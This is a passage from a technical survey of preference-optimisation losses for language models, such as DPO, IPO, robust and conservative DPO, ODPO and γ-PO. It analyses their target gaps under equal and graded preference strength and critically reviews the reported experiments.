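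| Agreement p | Logistic, α = 1 | Logistic, α = 0.5 | Hinge, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +4.1, −4.1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.8 | +13.9, −13.9 | +5.3, −10.6 | +10, −20 |
| 0.9 | +22.0, −22.0 | +13.4, −26.8 | +10, −20 |
| 0.99 | +46, −46 | +39, −78 | +10, −20 |
| 1 | no finite target | no finite target | +10, −20 |

With the hinge, a pair does not move if its agreement is below the threshold, and all pairs above the threshold get the same target. With one hard label per pair, every pair is again in the bottom row.

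### Penalties and fixed targets

Two earlier methods keep DPO's loss and add something to protect the chosen response. DPOP (DPO-Positive) subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference policy. With u_w for the chosen response's log-ratio and κ for the weight of the penalty, the loss is

L_DPOP = −E[ log σ( β · [ h − κ · max(0, −u_w) ] ) ].

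According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set this weight between 5 and 500. The penalty discourages displacement but doesn't prevent it, because a fall in the chosen response still lowers the loss if the rejected one falls more than 1 + κ times as far. In the opening example it fell 6.6 times as far, so the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.67 at κ = 5 but rises to 3.1 at κ = 50.

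Cho and colleagues object that DPOP's loss, like DPO's, can reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero. In a toy problem with four responses per prompt, DPOP kept the chosen response's probability from falling but hardly raised it on one prompt. When they trained a small language model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, DPOP made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, while DPO made both less likely.

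Cal-DPO sets a target for each response:

L_Cal-DPO = E[ −log σ(h) + ( u_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( u_l + 1/(2β) )² ].

At β = 0.1, this loss pulls the chosen response's log-ratio towards +5 and the rejected one's towards −5 for every hard-labelled pair. The target gap of 10 is twice IPO's at τ = 0.1. If 80% of annotators prefer the same response, the targets average about +3 and −3. Xiao and colleagues would ideally set each target to the response's true reward divided by β, which would make the loss depend on preference strength. They use fixed values because preference data don't include true rewards. Even true rewards would need a correction, because log Z(x) does not cancel when each response has its own target.

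Sun and colleagues object that the constraints added by Cal-DPO and DPOP may bias the optimisation and make the model generalise less well. This is plausible for Cal-DPO, because its squared terms pull back any response that has passed its target, however strong the preference. It is less convincing for DPOP, whose penalty is zero whenever the chosen response is at or above its starting probability. BPO also has biases, because α imposes a fixed ratio and the hinge version sets a fixed target. Sun and colleagues support the objection only with overall accuracy on mathematics problems, which other differences between the losses could also affect.

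Protecting the chosen response can also have drawbacks. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) find a trade-off, in theory and in experiments, between raising its probability and widening the reward margin. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPOP, with Cal-DPO and with DPO plus an imitation term. These three models had length-controlled win rates between 4.3% and 4.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.4% for plain DPO. The plain DPO model came from an earlier release, so tuning may account for part of the difference. Razin and colleagues suggest that plain DPO can also do well in general chat because the probability lost by the chosen response may often go to other answers that are just as good.

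## What each loss does when every pair is equally strong

Much of the difference between DPO, IPO and the later losses is in how they treat weak pairs relative to strong ones. This part disappears if every pair in a dataset is equally strong. The remaining differences depend on which measure of strength is equal and on how many labels each pair has.

### Equal agreement

Suppose that many annotators label every pair, that the same share p prefers the chosen response each time, and that no response appears in two pairs. DPO's best gap is then logit(p)/β for every pair, and IPO's is (2p − 1)/(2τ). The two are equal when

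τ = β · (2p − 1) / ( 2 · logit(p) ).

With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this gives τ = 0.06/2.77, or about 0.022, and both losses move every pair to a gap of 13.9. If β stays at 0.1, the τ that gives both losses the same gap is 0.025 for the narrowest majorities, 0.018 at 90% agreement and 0.011 at 99%. IPO compresses strong preferences relative to weaker ones, but this has no effect here because all the pairs are equally strong. A developer can therefore reach the same policy with either loss by tuning β for DPO or τ for IPO.

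The table gives the targets for all six losses in this case and in the more common case, where each pair has a single hard label.

| Loss | Many labels, 80% agreement on every pair | One hard label per pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Gap of 13.9 | No finite gap |
| IPO, τ = 0.022 | Gap of 13.9 | Gap of about 23 |
| KTO, equal weights | No finite gap, with 60% of the full pull | No finite gap, with the full pull |
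| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | Chosen response ahead by 1.08 in average log-probability per token | No finite lead |
| ORPO, odds term only | Chosen response's odds 4 times the rejected one's | No finite ratio |
| BPO, logistic, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | Log-ratios of +5.3 and −10.6 | No finite target |

In KTO, equal agreement acts like a change of learning rate, since 2p − 1 scales every update equally. In SimPO, the target margin becomes redundant, because β = 1.29 with no margin produces the same lead as β = 2 with γ = 1. ORPO's odds term has no temperature that a developer could use to retune its common ratio. BPO has a threshold, so if agreement were 60% on every pair, the version in the table would learn nothing from the dataset.

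With one hard label per pair, DPO keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses without limit. *VPO* (2024) gives this as one reason why DPO often becomes unstable over several epochs. Whether the widening is a mistake depends on the true agreement, meaning the share of people who would prefer the chosen response. If everyone would prefer it, the Bradley-Terry model prescribes an infinite gap, and IPO deliberately departs from the model by setting a finite target. If true agreement is 80% on every pair, DPO overshoots the correct gap on all of them, and IPO with τ = 0.022 overshoots it by two thirds.

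Some methods insert the strength label or the external reward gap into the loss as a margin, so that "much better" requires a larger gap than "slightly better". If every pair has the same label, the margin is a constant m and the DPO version of such a loss is −log σ( βh − m ) for every pair. If a method instead uses the label as a weight, equal labels only rescale the learning rate. In both cases, a developer could get the same effect without labels by setting the margin or the learning rate by hand. Equal labels also do not guarantee equal agreement among annotators, since "slightly better" may describe a preference that they all share or one that divides them.

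### Equal gaps along a ranking

Equal targets can contradict one another when a response appears in more than one pair. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, and that IPO trains all three pairs towards the same gap m. Gaps add up, so if the first two were equal to m, the third would be 2m. Let u be the gap between a and b, and v the gap between b and c. IPO minimises

(u − m)² + (v − m)² + (u + v − m)².

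Setting both slopes to zero gives 2u + v = 2m and u + 2v = 2m, so u = v = 2m/3 and the gap between a and c is 4m/3. Fisch and colleagues found the same 4/3 numerically. For a ranking of n responses with a label on every pair, neighbours end up 2m/n apart and the two ends 2(n − 1)m/n apart. With four responses, as in the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, those gaps are m/2 and 3m/2. IPO produces larger gaps between responses that are further apart in the ranking, even though every label is equally strong, because the ranking itself contains information about distance.

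DPO has the same conflict if 80% of annotators agree on each of the three pairs. Odds of 4 to 1 for a over b and for b over c imply odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for a over c, so no set of Bradley-Terry rewards gives 80% on all three pairs. At β = 0.1, DPO settles at gaps of 9.7, 9.7 and 19.4. IPO with the matching τ settles at 9.2, 9.2 and 18.5, so the two losses are close but no longer exactly equivalent. If each pair has one hard label instead, DPO has no conflict, because all three gaps can keep growing together.

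Every pair can have the same gap without contradiction when each one compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, because all the correct answers to a question can share one reward and all the incorrect ones another. If those rewards are 1 and 0, the best RLHF policy has a gap of 1/β on every such pair, which is the gap IPO trains towards when τ = β/2.

### Label smoothing

DPO can also have a single finite target. In 2023 Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which treats each recorded label as though a fraction ε of annotators had chosen the other response. This is label smoothing, a standard technique in training classifiers. The loss on a pair is

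L_cons = −(1 − ε) · log σ( βh ) − ε · log σ( −βh ).

Conservative DPO's loss has the same formula as DPO's average loss over many labels, with 1 − ε in place of p. Its minimum is therefore at h = logit(1 − ε)/β, which is about 22 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. Conservative DPO assumes that people agree at the same rate, 1 − ε, on every pair, so a pair on which 55% of people agree gets the same target as one on which 99% do. *RE-PO* similarly criticises standard alignment methods for treating all observed labels as equally reliable.

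On single hard labels, conservative DPO has the same target as IPO with τ = β / ( 2 · logit(1 − ε) ), or 0.023 for these settings. Once a pair passes the target, IPO pulls it back in proportion to the overshoot, while conservative DPO's pull is limited. The weight in conservative DPO is σ(−βh) − ε, which starts at 0.4 when ε is 0.1 and never falls below −0.1, so the strongest pull back is a quarter of the initial push.

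Smoothing suits a network that memorises each pair separately, because nothing else limits the gap. If the network instead learns from similar pairs together, their conflicting labels already keep the gap finite, and smoothing reduces it again. For instance, if 10% of the labels are wrong and the network averages over them, plain DPO implies 90% agreement, while conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 implies 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

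### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, made a correction in the opposite direction. They assume that someone or something has flipped a share ε of the labels at random, and they want to recover the loss on the labels as they were before. Let L(w, l) be DPO's loss with the recorded winner as the chosen response, and L(l, w) the loss with the labels swapped. The robust loss is

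L_rob = [ (1 − ε) · L(w, l) − ε · L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the label flips, the robust loss equals the DPO loss on clean data. A label is intact with probability 1 − ε and flipped with probability ε. In the average, the two terms in the swapped loss cancel, and the coefficient of the original loss is [ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.

Conservative DPO adds the swapped loss, whereas robust DPO subtracts it and divides by 1 − 2ε. With many labels per pair, of which a share q favours the chosen response, the minimum of the robust loss is where

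σ( βh ) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The next table compares the best gaps at β = 0.1, with ε = 0.1 for both modified losses.

| Recorded agreement q | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 15.2 | infinite |
| 1 | infinite | 22.0 | infinite |

Under conservative DPO, minority votes limit how strongly the model learns to prefer the majority response, whereas robust DPO corrects for them as labelling errors. When 90% of the recorded votes agree, the assumed 10% rate of flipped labels accounts for all the dissent, so robust DPO trains the model as if the true preference were unanimous.

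On a single hard label, robust DPO makes the runaway gap worse. DPO's loss approaches zero as h grows, but the robust loss falls without limit because of the subtracted term. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the robust loss's weight on a pair is DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.625 and never drops below 0.125. At ε = 0.4, it starts at 2.5 and never drops below 2, which is close to the constant push that made a model degenerate in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. The correction therefore relies on the network averaging over many pairs. The theoretical guarantee also requires a limit on the size of the policy's parameters, which keeps the gaps finite.

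To achieve this guarantee, robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

A developer also has to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes values from 0.05 to 0.2 as enough for most human annotation, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40%. Overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose true agreement is 90% on every pair and 10% of labels are flipped, so recorded agreement is 82%. With ε = 0.05, robust DPO's target agreement is 86%, slightly below the true 90%. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives 103%, which no finite gap can produce. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation.

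They reject the alternative of putting the flips inside the logarithm and minimising −log[ (1 − ε)σ(βh) + εσ(−βh) ], because the average value of this loss differs from DPO's loss on clean labels. That is true, but with many labels its minimum is at the same gap as the robust loss whenever that gap is finite. On a single hard label it levels off at −log(1 − ε) instead of falling without limit, so it may be the safer way to act on the same assumption.

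Papers sometimes confuse robust DPO with conservative DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* prints the robust loss with a plus sign and no denominator, which makes it the conservative DPO loss, and then analyses it as label smoothing. On AlpacaEval 2, the method it labels robust DPO has a length-controlled win rate of 47.8% for a Llama-3 model, against 46.8% for DPO, but it is unclear from the formula which of the two losses produced that result.

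### Flipping 40% of the labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on data where agreement is nearly equal across pairs. They built the pairs as in the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, using GPT-2 Large, but kept only those whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped each label with probability 0.4, so every pair had a 60% chance of a correct label, whatever its score difference. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each. This is less than two passes through the data, so the models had little time to memorise individual labels.

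If the network averages over similar pairs, the formulas predict a value of βh for each loss. The predictions below ignore conflicts along rankings and assume that both modified losses use ε = 0.4. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), an earlier method, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βh), whose minimum is at βh = 1 whatever the size of the majority.

| Loss | Predicted βh | Mean reward after 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
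|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | no finite value | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The rewards follow the predicted targets almost perfectly, and only the two smallest swap places at the end. Robust DPO matches the 0.99 that plain DPO reached on the clean labels. Plain DPO dropped to 0.72 after 400 steps before recovering.

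The settings could explain IPO's worse result, since lowering τ to about a quarter of β would give IPO the same target as DPO. The task also favours large gaps, because the classifier that scores the reviews never penalises one for being too positive. IPO might do better than DPO with a reward that a model can exploit by going too far.

Smoothing did help in RLHF, which trains a separate reward model first. On the flipped labels, ordinary RLHF reached a reward of 0.78, compared with 0.87 with a smoothed reward model and 0.94 with the robust correction. The double discount may do less harm in RLHF because the second stage of training can still push the model towards whichever response has the higher score.

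### Correct against incorrect answers

For BPO's mathematics data, Sun and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones. These pairs are a more natural case of equal strength in both agreement and external reward gap. The problems came from a public collection of 57,000, and training lasted two epochs. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on five sets of competition-level problems. It lists AIME 2024, an American competition with only 30 problems, separately from the average of the other four sets.

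| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of the other four | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.3% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| SLiC | 10.0% | 49.7% | 41.7% |
| IPO | 10.0% | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Cal-DPO | 20.0% | 49.5% | 43.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| DPOP | 23.3% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| BPO | 30.0% | 50.8% | 46.7% |

On this model, BPO scores 46.7%, which is 11.7 points above the base model's 35.0% and 5.7 points above DPO. The abstract mistakenly reports the 11.7 points as the gain over DPO. Most of BPO's lead over DPO comes from AIME, where BPO solved nine problems and DPO solved two. On the other four sets, IPO scores highest, and all the trained models are within two points of one another.

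The overall order fits the idea that protecting the chosen response matters, since DPOP, BPO and Cal-DPO all protect it and score higher than DPO, SLiC and IPO. Sun and colleagues also report that the chosen responses' implicit reward kept falling under the existing losses but rose under BPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected responses, beat four of the six preference losses. Without those 30 AIME problems, however, the three protective losses have no consistent advantage.

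BPO also leads DPO with other models, by 10.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.1 for a smaller Qwen model and 6.0 for an instruction-tuned Qwen model. BPO solved more AIME problems in all three cases. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the lead could still partly reflect how well each method was tuned. Sun and colleagues varied BPO's α and chose the values that performed best, but describe no similar search for DPO.

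### Changing the outer function

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the pairs fixed and changed only the loss. They applied six outer functions to the ordinary margin, βh, and to the balanced margin with α = 0.3. In the formulas, z is whichever margin the loss uses.

| Outer function | Finite target for a hard label? | Ordinary margin | Balanced margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−z)) | No | 41.0% | 44.5% |
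| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z) | Yes | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Squared, (z − 1)² | Yes | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| Exponential, e^(−z) | No | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| Truncated squared, max(0, 1 − z)² | Yes | 42.4% | 44.3% |
| Savage, 1/(1 + e^z)² | No | 42.7% | 43.7% |

BPO's headline figure of 46.7% was obtained with the hinge function, where balancing the margin adds 5.7 points. Balancing adds 3.5 points with DPO's own logistic function and less than one point with the squared and exponential functions.

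The ordinary-margin column is more useful for studying strength because it compares losses with and without a finite target on equally strong pairs. The three losses with a finite target average 42.4%, as do the three without one. The exponential loss, which keeps widening the gap for every pair without limit, scored highest. The squared loss did no better, although its target gap of 1/β solves the RLHF problem for rewards of 1 and 0. Infinite targets seem to have mattered little over two epochs, perhaps because training ended long before the gaps became extreme. The differences between the six losses are small enough that repeated runs might change their order.

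### Reasoning steps with corrupted digits

The losses ranked in a different order on a second set of equally strong pairs. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) started from the written solutions in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They split each solution into steps and used the true next step as the chosen response. To make the rejected response, they replaced each digit in that step with a random one, so that 48/2 = 24 might become 32/4 = 19, and skipped steps without digits. Anyone who checks the arithmetic would prefer the original, so agreement should be close to 100% on every pair.

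Fine-tuning Falcon2-11B, an open model, on the correct steps first raised its accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems from 54.7% to 55.4%. Training on the pairs then gave 58.9% with DPO, 56.4% with IPO, 55.4% with ORPO and 54.6% with KTO. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so DPO's lead over IPO is at most weak evidence that DPO does better.

How Lahlou and colleagues chose the settings weakens the comparison further. They selected them by accuracy on the GSM8K test set itself, which tends to inflate the scores. For DPO they tuned the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of epochs and β. For IPO and KTO they kept DPO's learning rate and number of epochs and varied only the regularisation. ORPO did best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, 800 times lower than DPO's, and an odds term weighted at 0.001. Its accuracy with those settings differs from the fine-tuned starting model's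 by less than one test problem. The model had probably hardly changed, so that run is weak evidence of how ORPO handles equally strong pairs.

KTO's result is more informative. Every chosen step is correct and every rejected step is wrong, so splitting the pairs into separately labelled examples doesn't mark any correct step as undesirable. KTO still ended below its starting point, though by less than the standard error.

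The choice of rejected response mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. Lahlou and colleagues had a weaker language model write the rejected steps, then corrupted the digits in them. DPO reached 53.7% with one such model and 56.1% with another. All these rejected steps are meant to be wrong, so equally strong pairs can still differ in how useful they are. Before corrupting the digits, Lahlou and colleagues tried robust DPO to handle generated steps that happened to be correct, but it did not help. This is probably because two correct steps are a tie, whereas robust DPO is designed for pairs in which the annotator picked the wrong winner.

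### Why the orders differ

Only DPO and IPO appear in both comparisons. IPO leads by 2.1 points on the BPO data, while DPO leads by 2.5 points on the corrupted steps. The disagreement is modest, and noise could account for much of it.

The pairs also differ in ways that strength does not capture. Sun and colleagues trained a base model on its own sampled complete solutions. Lahlou and colleagues trained on single human-written steps after fine-tuning the model on those same steps, which may have protected the chosen responses from likelihood displacement. The two steps in each of their pairs differ only in their digits. IPO's target is the same whether a step contains one digit or ten, so a single wrong digit may have to produce the whole gap. With many wrong digits, the gap easily exceeds the target, and IPO, unlike DPO, then reduces it. This could explain DPO's lead on corrupted steps,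 but nobody has tested it.

Tuning is the simplest explanation, because in each comparison the researchers had given the most attention to the method that won. Lahlou and colleagues developed their data for DPO and gave DPO the widest search. BPO was the new method in the other paper.

### Equal and unequal noise compared directly

A direct test would be to train with each loss on two versions of the same dataset, one with equal agreement on every pair and one with varying agreement but the same average. Im and Li come closest to this, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. In one version of their data, they flipped every label with the same probability. In the other, they drew each label with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the difference in true reward and ω sets the overall uncertainty, so weak preferences were flipped more often than strong ones. They chose ω to match the flip rates of the first version,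 which ranged from 0 to 50%.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained for two epochs on sets of statements that Anthropic wrote to test models for particular traits, and the results were averaged over ten runs. Accuracy on new statements followed a similar pattern with both kinds of noise, and depended on how well the model's internal representations separated the two kinds of statement. Accuracy withstood more noise on a set about making acausal trades (separation 18.3) than on one about removing safety precautions (separation 5.1).

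The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. In the theoretical model, the examples cluster tightly around two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so almost all of them have nearly the same reward difference. Drawing labels by strength therefore flips them at nearly the same rate, which explains why Im and Li can prove almost identical results for both versions. They also measure only whether the model ranks a new pair correctly. DPO and IPO can agree on every ranking while one of them moves the policy several times as far from its reference, and equal and unequal strength should affect that distance differently.

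## Losses that are told how strong each preference is

Some datasets record the strength of each preference, and a reward model can estimate it for the others. A developer can use this number in DPO's loss either as a margin, subtracted inside σ, or as a weight that multiplies the whole loss.

### A margin inside σ or a weight outside it

With m for the margin and w for the weight, the losses on a pair are

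L_margin = −log σ( βh − m )

L_weight = −w · log σ( βh ).

The factor that scales the pair's update is β · σ( m − βh ) in the first case and w · β · σ( −βh ) in the second. The table leaves out β and compares a "slightly better" pair (margin or weight 1) with a "much better" pair (margin or weight 3).

| βh so far | Margin: slight, strong | Ratio | Weight: slight, strong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
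| −3 | 0.98, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.95, 2.86 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.73, 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.50, 1.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.12, 0.50 | 4.2 | 0.05, 0.14 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.007, 0.047 | 7.1 | 0.002, 0.007 | 3 |

A margin makes little difference at the start of training, when the gradients from both pairs are close to their maximum. It matters later, because the gradient from the weak pair shrinks sooner than the gradient from the strong pair. A weight gives the strong pair three times the gradient throughout training, even when the policy strongly favours the rejected response, possibly because the label is false.

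With a single hard label, neither loss has a finite target gap. In the simplified case where gradient descent moves h directly, a margin eventually adds m to βh, while a weight adds only log w. The strong pair's βh therefore ends up 2 higher than the weak pair's with margins, and 1.1 higher with weights. At β = 0.1, these are differences of 20 and 11 in h.

Weights and margins also differ in their effect when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of them find the first response much better and 40% find the second slightly better. Weighting the "much better" votes by 3 and the "slightly better" votes by 1 raises the odds for the first response from 1.5 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, so the loss is lowest at an implied agreement of 82%. If every vote has the same grade, the weight cancels and the optimum stays at 60%. A margin moves the optimum even then, as SimPO's constant margin does.

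For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues tried both options on reward models, where the difference between two scores replaces βh. Meta's Llama 2 team had introduced the margin version and found that it made a helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different responses. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, report that the weighted version, known as scaled Bradley-Terry, did better than the margin version in the HelpSteer2 experiments. They also point out that weighting amounts to repeating the stronger pairs, so a "much better" pair counts as three copies of a "slightly better" one. The better option for a reward model may not be better for a policy, which has to write responses rather than just score them.

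### ODPO: an offset computed from scores

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) added a margin to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* and called the result ODPO. They justify the margin using the random noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. With this noise added to each response's implicit reward, σ(βh) is the probability that the chosen response has the higher reward, and σ(βh − m) is the probability that its reward is higher by more than m. ODPO maximises the second probability. As Khorasani and colleagues note, this is not the probability that an annotator would pick a particular grade, so ODPO does not model the strength labels themselves.

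In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the external reward gap:

m = α · log( score of chosen − score of rejected ), with α = 1.

The logarithm makes the offset negative for any gap below 1, which relaxes the target instead of raising it. A pair with gap g has a starting weight of g / (1 + g), compared with one half in DPO. In the film-review experiment, scores run from 0 to 2. Two positive reviews with scores of 1.95 and 1.85 have an offset of −2.3 and a starting weight of 0.09. A positive and a negative review with scores of 1.95 and 0.10 have an offset of only 0.6 and a starting weight of 0.65. On this data, ODPO therefore mainly reduces the starting weight of weak pairs, although Amini and colleagues present it as demanding more from strong ones.

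"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" tests ODPO by training GPT-2 Large on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs of film reviews, at 14 values of β and with two samples from each model. A run is on the Pareto frontier if no other run beat it on both positive sentiment and closeness to the reference policy. ODPO accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of the runs on the frontier at the three dataset sizes.

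A second experiment tried to make a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up, and ODPO's share of the frontier fell from 100% to 57%. Information about preference strength seems to have helped most when there were fewer pairs.

The third experiment used people's ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. A one-point gap gives an offset of zero, which makes the loss the same as DPO's, and the largest possible gap, six points, gives an offset of 1.8. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each percentage comes from 100 posts and has a standard error of about five percentage points, so only the 62% is clearly above half.

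One ablation supports the idea that lowering the targets for weak pairs matters. Amini and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with the raw score gap as the offset, which is never negative and so only raises targets. This still beat DPO, but it needed a KL divergence of about 1 to reach a reward of 0.8, compared with about 0.4 when the offset was the logarithm of the gap.

### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

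Numerical grades have a weakness that HelpSteer3's two groups of annotators illustrated, since one person's "better" may be another's "slightly better". Chittepu and colleagues replace grades with a further comparison. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. Training then uses the weaker pair's gap as the margin for the stronger pair:

L = −log σ( βh_strong − m ), where m is the current βh_weak.

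If the policy has separated the weaker pair by 0.8, the stronger pair gets a margin m of 0.8. The method treats m as a constant during the update, because otherwise the policy could lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep the loss from exploding, it also calculates m from a slowly changing copy of the policy and limits m to a fixed range.

How the annotators' comparisons are put together affects how often each preference pair is updated. In iterative sampling, every pair appears equally often as the stronger one. In random sampling, pairs are matched at random, so a pair that is stronger than 90% of the dataset is the stronger one in 90% of its comparisons, and a pair that is stronger than only 10% is the stronger one in 10%. Only the stronger pair receives an update, so random sampling adds a weight to the margin.

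Chittepu and colleagues compared the options on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.2-3B and six random seeds. They used the differences between the dataset's scores as true margins and to determine which of two preferences was stronger. They used UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, to compare the answers with those of plain DPO.

| Training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
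|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no margin | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| True gap as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| True gap as weight | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Inferred margin, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Inferred margin, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

True margins raised the win rate far more than true weights did, whereas weights did better than margins for HelpSteer2's reward models. The two results may be compatible, because weighting may help a model rank responses without helping it write them. In a second experiment, with 5,000 pairs, weighting gave the highest held-out accuracy of any method (64.0%, against 62.8% for DPO) but the lowest win rate (50.7%).

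True margins exceed 50% by 11.3 points, but a constant margin of 1, which contains no information about strength, accounts for 4.9 of those points. The other 6.4 may not all come from information about strength. UltraFeedback's gaps can be much larger than 1, so true margins also push the policy harder on average. A constant margin equal to the average true gap would separate the two effects, but the study did not include one.

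Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost nine points, but the resulting model gave worse answers than the one trained with random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues traced this to a trade-off in which the model ranked more of the weak, small-gap pairs correctly but fewer of the strong, large-gap ones. Held-out accuracy counts a pair with a gap of half a point as much as one with a gap of six, so a model can improve on that measure while getting worse at the distinctions that matter most. On RewardBench, a separate test of ranking, the same model scored higher than DPO on chat (87.7% against 75.7%) but lower on reasoning (69.8% against 75.9%). Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted noisy weak preferences.

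They support this with a bound on the errors of a classifier trained with margins. The bound grows with the sum of 1/m² over the training pairs, where m is a pair's margin, so one pair with a margin of 0.1 adds as much to the sum as 100 pairs with a margin of 1. Random sampling keeps most pairs with such small margins out of the training set.

In the experiment with 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences to determine which was stronger. Randomly sampled comparisons gave a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for margins taken from UltraFeedback's scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the difference was within the margin of error (11.1% against 10.4%). The language model's comparisons therefore worked at least as well as the "true" margins, which suggests either that the scores are noisy or that the extra weight on strong pairs helps. There is also reason for some caution about UltraRM's judgements,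 because they agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of a sample of prompts.

### γ-PO: higher targets for clear pairs

Two other methods treat weak pairs in opposite ways. γ-PO, from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, lowers the target margin for ambiguous pairs and raises it for clear ones. The paper's example is a question about relieving stress at work. Suggestions to go hiking and to stretch score 0.9 and 0.8, so a label preferring one to the other means little. Hiking and getting drunk score 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the preference clear.

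Despite this example, γ-PO does not use external scores during training. It reads strength off the policy's own reward gap, written d here, which in DPO is βh. For each pair i in a batch, it chooses a margin γ_i that minimises

E[ −log σ( d_i − γ_i ) ] + κ · KL( shares ‖ equal shares ).

A pair's share is its portion of the batch's total margin, and κ sets the penalty for unequal shares. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would reward inequality.) Khorasani and colleagues describe an implementation that fixes the total. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where d is small, so the method moves margin from pairs that the policy has not separated to pairs that it has separated. The policy then trains on −log σ( d_i − γ_i ).

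This counteracts DPO's tendency to concentrate on misranked pairs. With margins of 0.5 for a pair with d = −1 and 1.5 for a pair with d = 2, the update weights are 0.82 and 0.38. With a margin of 1 for both, they would be 0.88 and 0.27.

The paper describes the effect as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. Its theorem equates the values of the two losses, which gives the wrong sign for correctly ordered weak pairs, because a lower margin reduces their loss and smoothing increases it. The comparison with smoothing fits the updates better than the loss values. A lower margin and smoothing both weaken the update on an ambiguous pair, but only smoothing can eventually reverse its direction.

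Adding γ-PO to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.0 to 2.8 points for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 0.4 to 3.8 points for three of the models and 14.1 points for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B. Training took less than 1% longer.

If γ-PO works by resisting noise, its advantage should grow as more labels are wrong. The paper reports results for Mistral-7B trained using SimPO, with and without γ-PO, on data with some labels flipped at random. Averaged over the three benchmark scores, γ-PO's advantage was 2.1 points with no labels flipped, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20%. The advantage persisted with noisier labels but did not grow. Random flips are as likely to affect clear pairs as ambiguous ones, so this experiment does not directly test whether γ-PO copes with errors on weak pairs.

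### MADPO: more weight for weak pairs

Rho's margin-adaptive method, MADPO, starts from the finding in *β-DPO* that close pairs call for large updates and lopsided pairs for cautious ones. Rho first trains a reward model on the preference data. Its external reward gap g for a pair then sets the weight on that pair's DPO loss:

w = σ( c · g ) / σ( g ), or 1 if g ≤ −t.

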